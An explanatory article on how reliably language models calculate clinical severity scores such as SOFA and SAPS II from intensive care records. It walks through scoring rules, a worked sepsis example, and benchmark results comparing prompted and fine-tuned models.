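# How reliably language models calculate clinical scores from patient records

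## What a clinical score asks a reader of the record to compute

A clinical score is a number that a clinician or computer calculates from a patient's data, using a published rule, to grade how ill the patient is or how much risk they face. The most widely adopted score for organ failure in intensive care is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure) and adds the grades to give a total between 0 and 24. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023), in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, trace it to a 1994 conference in Versailles, where a working group of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine developed it for patients with sepsis. The "S" originally stood for "Sepsis-related" but soon came to stand for "Sequential" because the score also suits other critically ill patients.

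SOFA began as a way to describe illness across groups of patients, and *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) lists its later uses. A change of 2 points or more is now part of the definition of sepsis, and the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in the score as a surrogate marker, a stand-in for an outcome that would take longer to observe. Doctors also use the score to estimate a patient's chance of survival. In hospital data from Stockholm, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, found that the total on the second day in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.79 for death within 30 days. This means that if we randomly pick one patient who died and one who survived, the patient who died will have the higher total roughly 79% of the time.

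Hospitals keep the measurements used to calculate these scores in electronic records. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take such a record as text and produce a score within seconds. The score's accuracy depends on a series of small steps, most of them simple on their own.

### The common form

To calculate SOFA or a similar score, the reader of the record, human or machine, finds the worst value of each variable within a time window, usually 24 hours. Examples are the lowest platelet count and the highest bilirubin. For urine, the reader uses the total over the day. A published rule table converts these values into a subscore for each variable or organ system. The reader then adds the subscores and compares the total, or its change since an earlier day, with a threshold.

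The SOFA total is S = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + f₆(w₆), where each w is the worst value or values in one organ system and each f is that system's row in the rule table. Each f is a step function, which stays flat over a range of values and then jumps. A misread value therefore often leaves the total unchanged, but sometimes changes it a lot.

A clinical score depends as much on the time window the values come from as on the table that assigns the points. Helleberg and colleagues use the calendar day, from 00:00 to 23:59, while other scores use a window that starts at admission. In Harrison, Yadav and colleagues (2013), *Validation of Computerized Automatic Calculation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score*, a human scorer used the wrong 24 hours and got a total that was off by 11 points.

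### The SOFA table

The version below comes from *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), in which a task force of 19 specialists redefined sepsis.

| Organ system and measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration: oxygen ratio (PaO₂/FiO₂), mmHg | ≥400 | <400 | <300 | <200 with respiratory support | <100 with respiratory support |
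| Coagulation: platelets, thousands per µl | ≥150 | <150 | <100 | <50 | <20 |
| Liver: bilirubin, mg/dl | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | >12.0 |
| Cardiovascular: mean arterial pressure (MAP), mmHg, or drug dose, µg/kg/min | MAP ≥70 | MAP <70 | dopamine <5, or any dobutamine | dopamine above 5 and up to 15, or up to 0.1 of either epinephrine or norepinephrine | dopamine above 15, or more than 0.1 of either epinephrine or norepinephrine |
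| Central nervous system: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | <6 |
| Renal: creatinine, mg/dl, or urine output, ml/day | <1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or urine <500 | >5.0, or urine <200 |

The oxygen ratio divides the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, so a low ratio means the lungs pass little of the oxygen they receive into the blood. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. The four drugs in the cardiovascular row support the circulation, and a dose counts only if the patient receives it for at least an hour. The Glasgow Coma Scale adds marks for eye opening, movement and speech to give a total from 3 to 15, where 15 is the best.

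Some of the ranges overlap on purpose, and a value gets the points for the most severe range it falls in. A platelet count of 40 is below 150, 100 and 50, so it gets 3 points. The cardiovascular and renal rows each list more than one kind of evidence, and the score is again based on the worst finding. For example, a patient with normal creatinine but almost no urine output gets 4 renal points.

SAPS II, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, uses 12 physiological measurements, age, type of admission and three underlying diseases. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Outcome of Delirium among Patients Admitted to ICUs* lists the diseases as AIDS, metastatic cancer and blood cancer. The total ranges from 0 to 163, according to *Factors associated with life-sustaining treatment restriction in a general intensive care unit*, and a formula converts it into a probability of dying in hospital.

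### From a score to a label: the Sepsis-3 rule

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. No single test detects it, and this is why Singer and colleagues tied the label to SOFA. Under their rule, known as Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if two things hold:

- doctors suspect or have confirmed an infection, and
- the SOFA total has risen acutely by at least 2 points because of it.

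The first condition, suspected infection, also depends partly on reading the record. For research, Singer and colleagues suggest treating an infection as suspected when the record has both an order for antibiotics and a sample sent for culture. The antibiotics must follow within 72 hours if the culture came first, and the culture must follow within 24 hours if the antibiotics came first.

The second condition needs a baseline to measure the rise from. Singer and colleagues assume a baseline of zero unless the patient is known to have had an organ problem before the infection. In a general hospital population with suspected infection, a SOFA score of 2 or more was associated with a risk of death of about 10%. They add that SOFA is meant for characterising septic patients, not managing them, and that doctors should not delay treating an infection because a patient has fewer than 2 points.

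The 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* still diagnoses sepsis by a rise of at least 2 SOFA points, but the table that assigns those points has since been revised. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents the first revision since 1996, tested on data from 3.3 million patients. The revision lowers the oxygen ratio thresholds from 400, 300, 200 and 100 to 300, 225, 150 and 75, and changes the bilirubin thresholds to 1.2, 3, 6 and 12. A bilirubin of 2.5 scores 2 points in the old table and 1 in the new.

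Sepsis-3 is based on the original SOFA score, so Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, advise researchers to compute both versions for a time. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (2026) reports that the two versions mostly agree on who has sepsis, and that the new respiratory and renal rules are the main cause of disagreement. A request for a patient's SOFA score is therefore now ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

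### One patient, two days

*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2026) is the most detailed study of language models on this task. It converts records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays, into text and attaches to each a step-by-step calculation for models to learn from. One example concerns a 75-year-old man with a suspected infection.

His record is a long list of entries, each with a name, a time and a value. It opens with a diastolic blood pressure of 49 and a systolic pressure of 105, both from about 22 hours before the end of the window, and continues with more blood pressures, the three parts of the coma scale and the oxygen fraction. The entries are not grouped by organ system. A reader also has to calculate some SOFA inputs before looking them up in the scoring table. Staniek and colleagues derive mean arterial pressure from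 the systolic and diastolic readings. The usual estimate is the systolic pressure plus twice the diastolic, divided by three, so the first pair gives (105 + 2 × 49) / 3 = 67.7.

For the nervous system, his lowest marks of the day are 4 for eye opening, 6 for movement and 1 for speech. They add up to 4 + 6 + 1 = 11, which scores 2 points because it is between 10 and 12. His lowest mean arterial pressure is 55.3, which is below 70, and he receives none of the four drugs, so the cardiovascular subscore is 1. For the lungs, the lowest oxygen pressure is 100 and the oxygen fraction is 0.5, and 100 / 0.5 = 200. That is below 300 but not below 200, so he gets 2 points. His platelets, bilirubin and kidney values are all in the normal column and score 0 each. The total is 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 5.

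The example then moves on to the next 24 hours, in which his urine output falls from 1,095 ml to 150 ml.

| Organ system | First day | Points | Next day | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central nervous system | coma scale 11 | 2 | coma scale 11 | 2 |
| Cardiovascular | MAP 55.3, no drugs | 1 | MAP 65.3, no drugs | 1 |
| Respiration | oxygen ratio 200 | 2 | oxygen ratio 200 | 2 |
| Coagulation | platelets 310 | 0 | platelets 310 | 0 |
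| Liver | bilirubin 1 | 0 | bilirubin 1 | 0 |
| Renal | urine 1,095 ml, creatinine 0.4 | 0 | urine 150 ml, creatinine 0.4 | 4 |
| Total | | 5 | | 9 |

A urine output of 150 ml is below 200, which is worth 4 points whatever the creatinine level. This single value raises the total from 5 to 9. Because an infection is suspected, the 4-point rise changes the label from "no sepsis" to "sepsis". A reader who checked the creatinine but overlooked the urine output would report a score of 5 on both days and no sepsis.

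Blood pressure also changed, by 10 mmHg, but this did not affect the score because 55.3 and 65.3 are in the same range. By contrast, the renal row has no urine output entry for 1 or 2 points, so with normal creatinine the subscore jumps from 0 at 500 ml to 3 at 499 ml. For this man, a one-millilitre difference at that cutoff would change the label. The accuracy a reader needs therefore depends on the variable and on how close the patient's value is to a cutoff.

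The label also depends on the baseline. Staniek and colleagues compare each day with the one before because they want to predict sepsis a day ahead. The later values are therefore forecasts, which adds a difficulty separate from the calculation. Under Singer and colleagues' rule, this man's baseline would be zero if he had no known organ trouble before the infection, and his 5 points on the first day would already meet the threshold.

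### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its main component is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running the network through an enormous body of text. At each point, the network computes the probability of every possible continuation, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable.

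Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Compositionality in Time Series* (Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler, 2025) compares this to forecasting a time series, where the sentence is the series and the next word is the value to predict.

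Suppose the text so far ends with "The coma scale sums to 11, so the nervous system subscore is". The correct next token is "2". An ordinary program would find it by comparing 11 with the stored limits 10 and 12. A language model has no such comparison built in, so its network has to give "2" a high probability through the same general calculation that completes a sentence about the weather. It may do so very dependably, but its design doesn't guarantee it. Chatbots also commonly pick tokens with some randomness, so the same record can yield different totals on two runs.

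Four ways of working with such a model come up again and again in research on clinical scores.

With written steps, also called a chain of thought, the model writes out its working before it gives the final number. Once it has written the six subscores, it can calculate the total from them instead of from the entire record. If a subscore is wrong, the model carries that error into the total.

A prompt is the text a model has to continue, and a one-shot prompt contains the task and one worked example. Staniek and colleagues' sepsis prompt gives the SOFA table, the sepsis rule, a complete calculation for a 63-year-old man whose total goes from 6 to 5, and then the measurements of a new patient. It is also an open-book prompt, because it includes the rule table and the model doesn't have to recall it from training. The model's parameters don't change, so it can use only what it learned earlier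 and what the prompt contains.

Fine-tuning is further training on many examples of one task, and it changes the model's parameters or adds new ones. Staniek and colleagues used 15,000 examples, each containing a patient's measurements, the question, and the correct calculation, which an ordinary program had written by filling in a fixed template. They started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and trained a comparatively small set of extra parameters, which took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. The training examples did not include the SOFA table, only thousands of cases that applied its rules, for example by giving 2 points to a patient with a coma scale score of 11.

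When a language model calls code, other software does part of the work. The model writes a short program or fills in a request to a ready-made calculator. The surrounding software runs it and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. A processor adds 2, 1 and 2 correctly every time, provided the model has passed it those numbers. Ordinary software can also do the whole job without a language model, as the scoring algorithm of Helleberg and colleagues does using R, SQL and C++.

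### Reading, choosing, applying, adding

A correct total takes four separate abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

Reading means getting the right values out of the record. The data used by Staniek and colleagues cover 131 clinical variables, of which SOFA uses 15 directly. The entries are in chronological order, with all the variables mixed together. For the 75-year-old man's second day, a correct reading gives a urine output of 150 ml for the right 24 hours.

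The reader must then choose between the original table and SOFA-2, between the creatinine limits and the urine limits, and between the general rule and an exception to it. Staniek and colleagues built a second version of the same patient to teach exceptions. His measurements are identical, but the record adds diagnosis codes for lymphoma and chronic liver disease, and he receives kidney replacement therapy. Under the exceptions they adopted, these facts fix the coagulation subscore at 4, the liver subscore at 2 and the renal subscore at 4, whatever the laboratory values are. His urine output still drops to 150 ml, but his total is 15 on both days, so the label is "no sepsis".

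To apply the rule, the reader compares a value with the limits in the table, and the man's oxygen ratio of exactly 200 falls on one of those limits. Singer and colleagues require a ratio below 200 for 3 points, but the original table, as reprinted by Moreno and colleagues, requires "200 or less". If the man was on respiratory support, he gets 2 points under the first version and 3 under the second, which makes his first-day total 5 or 6. A model that confuses "below" with "at most" will make the same one-point error whenever a value falls exactly on a limit.

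Adding means summing the six subscores and, for sepsis, subtracting the earlier total and comparing the difference with 2. A pocket calculator handles this arithmetic well, but a language model working without code has to predict the sum as it predicts any other token. It uses the subscores it has already written down, whether or not they are correct.

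## Correct steps and correct totals

A model can apply every rule correctly and still report the wrong score. On the second day, the 75-year-old man's urine output fell to 150 ml. If a model misreads this as 1,150 ml, it looks up 0 renal points, adds 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0 and reports a total of 5. The lookup and the addition are both correct for the number it read, but the true total is 9, and because of the error the man is no longer classified as having sepsis.

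To catch this, Staniek and colleagues grade each step of a written answer in two ways. A step has derivation correctness if its number follows by the rule from the numbers the model wrote before it, even if those are wrong. It has value correctness if its number matches the one an ordinary program computes from the real record. In the example, the model wrote 1,150 ml and assigned 0 points. The table does give 0 points for 1,150 ml with normal creatinine, so the derivation is correct, but the value is wrong because the real record gives 4 points.

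A model can also break a scoring rule and still give the correct subscore. Suppose it writes 75 for the man's lowest mean arterial pressure that day, which was really 65.3, and then gives him 1 cardiovascular point. A pressure of 75 is worth 0 points, so the step breaks the rule, but 1 is the correct subscore for 65.3. A wrong input can also leave the subscore unchanged. One model in the study gave the correct bilirubin for only 29% of records but the correct liver subscore for 90%.

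HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model that Staniek and colleagues also tried, gave one patient a current SOFA score of 4 and a score of 6 for the next day, but called this a one-point increase. It then wrote that a suspected infection overrides the need for a second point, and concluded that the patient would develop sepsis, which did not happen. The subtraction and the claim about infection are both wrong, but the sepsis label still follows from the model's own totals, because a rise from 4 to 6 with a suspected infection meets the Sepsis-3 rule.

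### Continuing from a correct history

A third measure, forced derivation correctness, shows whether a model can apply a rule when the earlier steps are correct. The evaluators replace everything the model has written up to a given step with the correct text, and the model then produces the next step. Staniek and colleagues report this measure for the second day's scores.

A model's answer can follow from the earlier steps much more often when evaluators supply correct versions of those steps. Llama 70B, the largest model in the study, gives a respiratory subscore that follows from its own numbers 31% of the time and from correct numbers 83% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B's total follows from its own subscores 85% of the time and from correct ones 99.8% of the time. Adding six small numbers is about equally easy in both cases, so arithmetic is unlikely to explain Qwen's gap. Format may explain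 part of it. The grading software is built for a fixed template, which the evaluators' history always follows, and Staniek and colleagues acknowledge that it may penalise models that write their answers differently.

Giving a model the correct earlier values can also lower its derivation correctness. Llama 70B's figure for the change in SOFA between the two days drops from 89% to 48%. This happens because a model that wrongly predicts the same total for both days only has to write a difference of zero, which counts as a correct derivation, but a model given the true totals of 5 and 9 has to subtract. Ordinary derivation correctness can therefore overstate the ability of a model whose mistakes leave it with easier arithmetic.

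Training and use differ in the same way. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) describes how a model in training predicts each step from correct earlier steps, but in use it must rely on its own earlier predictions, so errors can accumulate over a long answer. This seems to have little effect on the fine-tuned model in the sepsis study, whose ordinary and forced figures for the second day's subscores and total never differ by much more than 3 percentage points.

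### Six models on the first day's SOFA score

Staniek and colleagues started with 44,858 adult intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, each at least 24 hours long. They split the stays by patient, so that nobody appears in both the training and test data, and drew 15,000 examples for training and 3,000 for testing.

They compared the fine-tuned Llama model with five models that had no special training for the task. These five are open models, whose parameters anyone can download: two sizes of Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Me-LLaMA (a Llama model further trained on medical texts), a DeepSeek model and Qwen3.6-27B, which dates from April 2026. They gave each of these five a one-shot prompt.

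The table gives the percentage of first-day SOFA results that matched the record. Its last row gives how often the total followed from the model's own subscores (derivation correctness).

| | Llama 8B | Me-LLaMA 8B | DeepSeek | Llama 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central nervous system | 63.3 | 47.8 | 23.9 | 79.4 | 98.2 | 99.8 |
| Cardiovascular | 40.5 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 98.5 |
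| Respiration | 22.3 | 17.2 | 12.8 | 41.1 | 65.2 | 99.6 |
| Coagulation | 61.4 | 49.7 | 42.8 | 76.1 | 86.8 | 99.9 |
| Liver | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.8 | 80.9 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Renal | 54.0 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 73.5 | 83.3 | 99.7 |
| Total matches the record | 11.1 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 23.6 | 44.1 | 97.9 |
| Total follows from own subscores | 54.3 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

Llama 70B's total equals the sum of its own subscores 89% of the time but is right only 24% of the time. Most of its wrong totals are therefore correct sums of wrong subscores, so finding no error in the model's addition is weak evidence that the score is right.

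Qwen and Llama 70B are the two strongest one-shot models. Qwen's totals equal the sum of its subscores less often than Llama 70B's do, but they are right nearly twice as often because Qwen's subscores are better. Both models do worst on the respiration and cardiovascular rows. These are also the rows where the reader has to calculate an input before looking up the subscore: the oxygen ratio for respiration and the mean arterial pressure for the cardiovascular system.

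With 3,000 test examples, the sampling error on each figure is roughly 2 percentage points or less, far too small to explain the differences between these models. Staniek and colleagues checked this by randomly swapping answers between two models 10,000 times. For the intermediate scores, none of the swaps produced a difference as large as the observed one.

On a different task, forecasting the next day's sepsis label, the fine-tuned model's F1 is only 0.25, compared with 0.23 for Llama 8B with a one-shot prompt. F1 is a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Only 7.3% of the test examples are positive, so a program that always answered "no sepsis" would be right 92.7% of the time, more often than any model in the study.

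### How small errors multiply

Suppose a score takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability that all n steps are right is pⁿ. The version of SAPS II that Staniek and colleagues use adds points for 13 variables, so n is at least 13.

- At 99% per step, all 13 are right with probability 0.99¹³ ≈ 0.88.
- At 95% per step, the figure is 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51.
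- At 90% per step, it is 0.90¹³ ≈ 0.25.

For all 13 steps to be right in 99% of cases, a model needs to get each step right 99.92% of the time, which allows about one error in 1,300 steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, all 13 will be right in only about 51% of cases.

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) gives the probability of success as p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. This formula holds whether or not the steps are independent. But studies usually report how often each step is right overall, which can be higher or lower than the conditional probability used in the formula.

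Research on long model computations has found both lower and higher accuracy than the simple product of step accuracies predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at repetitive tasks such as shifting every letter of a text along the alphabet. Each letter is a separate problem, so the simple product should apply, but errors accumulate faster than the number of steps, and accuracy drops sharply beyond a certain length. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula only loosely fits language models because they can refer back to everything they have written, and it cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall partway through a sequence.

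Writing more steps does not always improve accuracy either. *Through the Valley* (2025) tested small models on 400 arithmetic problems and found that most became less accurate after training on 8,000 long worked solutions, while their answers became much longer. Accuracy gradually recovered with more training data. This may help explain why the DeepSeek model above came last despite specialising in reasoning, though a mismatch with the template is at least as plausible.

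### Why the totals beat the product

Qwen's six subscore accuracies multiply to

0.982 × 0.688 × 0.652 × 0.868 × 0.900 × 0.833 ≈ 0.29.

Its totals were right 44% of the time. The other models' totals were also right more often than the product predicts. Llama 70B got 24% right, compared with a predicted 9%, and Llama 8B got 11% right, compared with a predicted 1%. The simple formula therefore underestimates accuracy here.

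The 5% tolerance, which counts a number as correct if it is within 5% of the true one, changes almost nothing for SOFA. Subscores are whole numbers from 0 to 4, so any error in one exceeds 5%. A total that is off by one point passes only if the true total is at least 20 out of 24, which means severe failure of almost every organ. Staniek and colleagues chose 5% over 10% because the wider margin would have counted wrong totals as correct.

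Errors can also cancel. If a model gives the 75-year-old man one cardiovascular point too many and one respiratory point too few, his total is still correct. If Qwen's errors were independent, exactly two of its subscores would be wrong in about 23% of records. If every error were also a single point, and equally likely to be too high or too low, the two errors would cancel in half of those records, raising the share of correct totals from 29% to about 40%.

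That estimate is generous. Some errors are larger than one point, and some can't cancel each other. Overlooking the worst value, a common error, can make a subscore too low but never too high. The estimate also assumes perfect addition, but Qwen's total doesn't match the sum of its subscores in 20% of records. Cancelling probably explains only part of the gap.

The rest presumably comes from errors that cluster in the same records. Suppose two subscores are each right in 70% of records. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of records, but if the errors always occur together, both are right in 70%. If Qwen's errors clustered perfectly, all six subscores would be right in 65% of records, the accuracy of its weakest subscore. The observed 44% lies between the two extremes.

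Answers that the grading software cannot read count as wrong on every subscore, but they could account for only a little clustering. Qwen's nervous system subscore is right in 98.2% of records, so at most 1.8% of its answers can have been unreadable, which would raise the product only from 29% to about 31%. A more likely cause is that some records are harder than others. A model has more chances to go wrong with a very ill patient on several drugs than with a patient whose values are all well within the normal range. Staniek and colleagues report the accuracy of each subscore separately, but not the number of records in which all six were right, which would distinguish clustering from cancelling.

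The weakest models must get some totals right by luck. Most patients' totals fall within a fairly narrow range, so a total based on faulty working will sometimes be correct. A correct total from one of these models is therefore poor evidence that its steps were correct.

The pattern of errors matters little once every step is nearly perfect. Whatever the pattern, the probability that all the steps are right is at least 1 minus the sum of their error rates. The fine-tuned model's six error rates add up to 2.5%, so all its subscores must be right in at least 97.5% of records. They can all be right in at most 98.5% of records, which is the accuracy of its weakest subscore. Qwen's error rates add up to more than 100%, so the lower bound gives no information.

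### The age table in the SAPS II prompt

The gap between the fine-tuned model and the others is widest for SAPS II. The fine-tuned model gets the total right 99% of the time, while the one-shot models get it right 2% to 14% of the time, even though their prompts include the rule table. Part of the gap comes from an error in the prompt, so it is weaker evidence against relying on a prompt than it looks.

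The prompt lists the age points separately from the rest of the rule table, and they do not match the published score. The published points below come from *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version*, a reprint of the table, with two misprinted age labels corrected.

| Age | Published points | Points in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–59 | 7 | 12 |
| 60–69 | 12 | 15 |
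| 70–74 | 15 | 16 |
| 75–79 | 16 | none given |
| 80 and over | 18 | 18 |

Someone seems to have left out the 7 and moved the next three values up a row. As a result, the prompt's thresholds give a 70-year-old 16 points, but its worked example gives a 70-year-old woman 15, as the published score does.

If the reference answers use the published points, as the example suggests, a model that follows the printed thresholds exactly will be wrong for everyone between 40 and 74, has no rule for ages 75 to 79, and is certain to be right only for patients under 40 or over 79. The results fit this well. The one-shot models copied the age correctly in at least 90% of records, but their age points were right in only 9–20%. Adult intensive care patients are mostly between 40 and 79, so we would expect a low figure from models that followed their instructions. The fine-tuned model didn't need the printed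 thresholds because it learned from the reference calculations, and it scored 100%.

Whether this error pushes the total outside the 5% tolerance depends on the patient's age and true total. SAPS II totals are larger than SOFA totals, so the tolerance allows larger errors. The prompt adds one point too many for a patient aged 70 to 74, which passes if the true total is at least 20. It adds three for a patient in their sixties, which passes only if the true total is at least 60, and five for a patient aged 40 to 59, which passes only if it is at least 100. Many middle-aged patients would therefore get a wrong total from this error alone.

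An error of that size would also matter clinically. The formula that converts the total into a risk of death comes from the original study, *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)* (1993), which developed and tested the score on 13,152 patients. The woman in the worked example has a total of 37, which gives a predicted risk of 20%. Five extra points would raise that risk to 29%.

Qwen's totals would probably have been poor even with a correct age table, because multiplying its accuracies for the other 12 variables gives only about 1%. Its accuracy on the oxygen ratio is 20%, nearly as low as on age. The worked example may have caused errors here too. It gives the woman 6 points for an oxygen ratio of 770, although the rule table awards points for this ratio only to patients on mechanical ventilation, and the printed part of her record doesn't mention a ventilator. A model that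 assumes she is breathing unaided would give 0, and a 6-point difference is far outside the tolerance for a total of 37.

The SAPS II comparison therefore overstates the advantage of fine-tuning by an unknown amount. Rerunning the one-shot models with the correct age points would take little work and remove much of this uncertainty. The SOFA results are better evidence because they do not depend on the age table.

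### What the comparison with one-shot prompts supports

Staniek and colleagues conclude that small fine-tuned models outperform much larger models that are only prompted, and that learning such rules takes more supervision than a single example provides. Their SOFA results support this for the models they tested. But they compare models fine-tuned on 15,000 examples with models given one example in the prompt. They acknowledge that this shows the value of training on the task, and they leave prompts with several examples for later work. Ten well-chosen examples might narrow the gap, especially if they covered the drugs and the ventilator rules.

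The weakness of one-shot prompts may also be temporary. Qwen3.6-27B is considerably newer than Llama 70B and has less than half as many parameters, yet with a one-shot prompt it gets the total right 44% of the time, compared with 24% for Llama 70B. This improvement came without any training on the task's 15,000 examples. The data rules kept closed models such as GPT and Claude out of the study, so it has no figures for the models most people would now use.

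The fine-tuned model's 98% comes from a test that closely matched its training. The same program wrote the reference calculations for both, in the same template and for patients from the same database. Staniek and colleagues have not tested the model on another database or on records with different wording. The model also got 63 of 3,000 totals wrong (2.1%), on a task where the program that wrote the answers makes no errors by definition.

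### Frontier models

Early tests of the leading chatbots used an easier task. Saner, Saner and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Languages*, wrote realistic intensive care scenarios, which require much less searching than a raw record, and asked three chatbots for the SOFA score. The correlation with the true totals was 0.92 for ChatGPT 4.0 Plus and 0.59 for Google's Bard. Correlation is a weak measure of correctness, because a chatbot that added 2 points to every patient's true score would have a perfect correlation and no correct totals. The test was also small, since the p-value for Bard, 0.07, implies only about ten scenarios.

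*M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a current test on raw records. It tested GPT 5.5, GPT 5.4 Mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between May and July 2026 on 28 tasks, including SOFA, SAPS II and APS III, the physiological part of a related severity score. The models wrote programs that computed each score for all 94,458 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, rather than reading one patient's record and writing out the steps.

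When the two GPT models worked from the raw tables, their SOFA results matched the reference in 81% of cases on average, and in 85% when they also had written rules. When the database still contained ready-made tables of intermediate values, their results matched in at least 94% of cases without extra guidance. This difference suggests that the main difficulty was finding and preparing the inputs, more than knowing how to calculate the score.

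The 81% is an average over seven columns, presumably the six subscores and the total, so the total alone may be right less often. Qwen's seven figures from the sepsis study, averaged the same way, give 77%, although its totals were right only 44% of the time. The records and tasks are too different for a ranking, but the calculation shows that an average over columns can be much higher than the accuracy of the totals.

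Ill and colleagues report that written guidance improved SAPS II results by 4 to 6 percentage points for the GPT models and by about 1 point or less for the Claude models. Under their strict test, a run passes only if every column reaches a set match rate, between 85% and 100% depending on the task. Across all 28 tasks, the GPT models passed in 13 of 280 runs without guidance and 25 with it, while the Claude models passed in 25 without it and 37 with it. In most of the GPT models' failed runs, the programs found the right patients or time periods, and only the values were wrong.

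These figures measure agreement with a widely used public program, which Ill and colleagues do not treat as clinically correct in every detail. The pattern of error also differs from that in the sepsis study. A model that writes out each patient's score can make a mistake on one patient and not the next, whereas a mistake in a program recurs for every patient it applies to. Neither M4Bench nor the chatbot test had a frontier model read a single patient's raw record and work out the score in text, so there is no frontier result to compare with Qwen's 44%.

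## Finding the worst value in a long record

The reader has to get the right number out of the record before applying the rule table, and a mistake at this step can make the subscore wrong. Extraction means copying a value that is already in the record, such as the creatinine result from a 6 a.m. blood test. Aggregation means computing one value from several entries, as a minimum, maximum, sum or ratio. The 75-year-old man's urine output of 1,095 ml is an aggregate because the reader has to add up separate amounts listed in his record.

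### Copying one value and combining many

When a language model produces the next token, it gives more weight to the earlier parts of the text that seem relevant. This suits extraction, because the word "creatinine" in a question matches the same word in the record. But nothing in the record marks an entry as the lowest. To determine whether a systolic pressure of 88 is the worst of the day, the model has to compare it with all the other systolic pressures from that day.

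Missing one entry is more likely to make a sum wrong than a minimum. Suppose a record has 24 blood pressure readings and a model misses one at random. Its minimum is wrong only if that reading was the lowest, a 1 in 24 chance. If it misses one of 24 urine entries, the total is always wrong. If the entries are equal, missing one makes the total about 4% too low, which is just within the 5% tolerance in the sepsis study. Missing two makes it about 8% too low, which is outside the tolerance.

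To find the lowest mean arterial pressure, the reader has to calculate it for every pair of systolic and diastolic readings in the day. The man's first pair gives 67.7, and the next two, 117/52 and 127/56, give 73.7 and 79.7. The two values in a pair aren't always next to each other in the record. In the second pair, three coma scale entries come between the diastolic and the systolic value.

Written steps could help, since a model could list the pairs or keep a running total. But the one-shot prompt that Staniek and colleagues used requires models to answer only in the format of the worked example, which gives the minimum and the total without the readings behind them. A model that follows this format and has no separate reasoning stage must produce a number like 1,095 without any written working.

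### Accuracy on the first day's values

The table shows how often each model gave the right value for the first 24 hours, before any points were assigned. Urine output appears twice because SOFA and SAPS II both use it and each score had its own prompt.

| Percentage correct | Llama 8B | Me-LLaMA 8B | DeepSeek | Llama 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest creatinine | 88.7 | 66.6 | 40.8 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
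| Lowest platelets | 92.2 | 67.6 | 66.4 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 99.7 |
| Highest bilirubin | 29.9 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 99.9 |
| Oxygen ratio | 14.0 | 9.0 | 5.9 | 55.9 | 56.2 | 99.8 |
| Lowest mean arterial pressure | 3.6 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Total urine, SOFA prompt | 10.2 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 96.6 |
| Total urine, SAPS II prompt | 11.9 | 19.1 | 8.3 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 97.4 |

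Creatinine and platelets come from blood tests, which hospitals usually run once or a few times a day. The day's highest creatinine is often its only creatinine, so finding it is close to plain extraction, and Llama 70B gets it right 97% of the time. Nurses and monitors record urine and blood pressure far more often. No one-shot model gets the urine total right in more than 36% of records, or the lowest mean arterial pressure in more than 32%. The SOFA values all come from the same records, so the length of the text can't explain the differences in accuracy.

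The fine-tuned model reaches 99% on mean arterial pressure and about 97% on urine, also without writing out intermediate steps. So a model with 8 billion parameters can learn this kind of aggregation on records of this length, at least when they resemble its training records.

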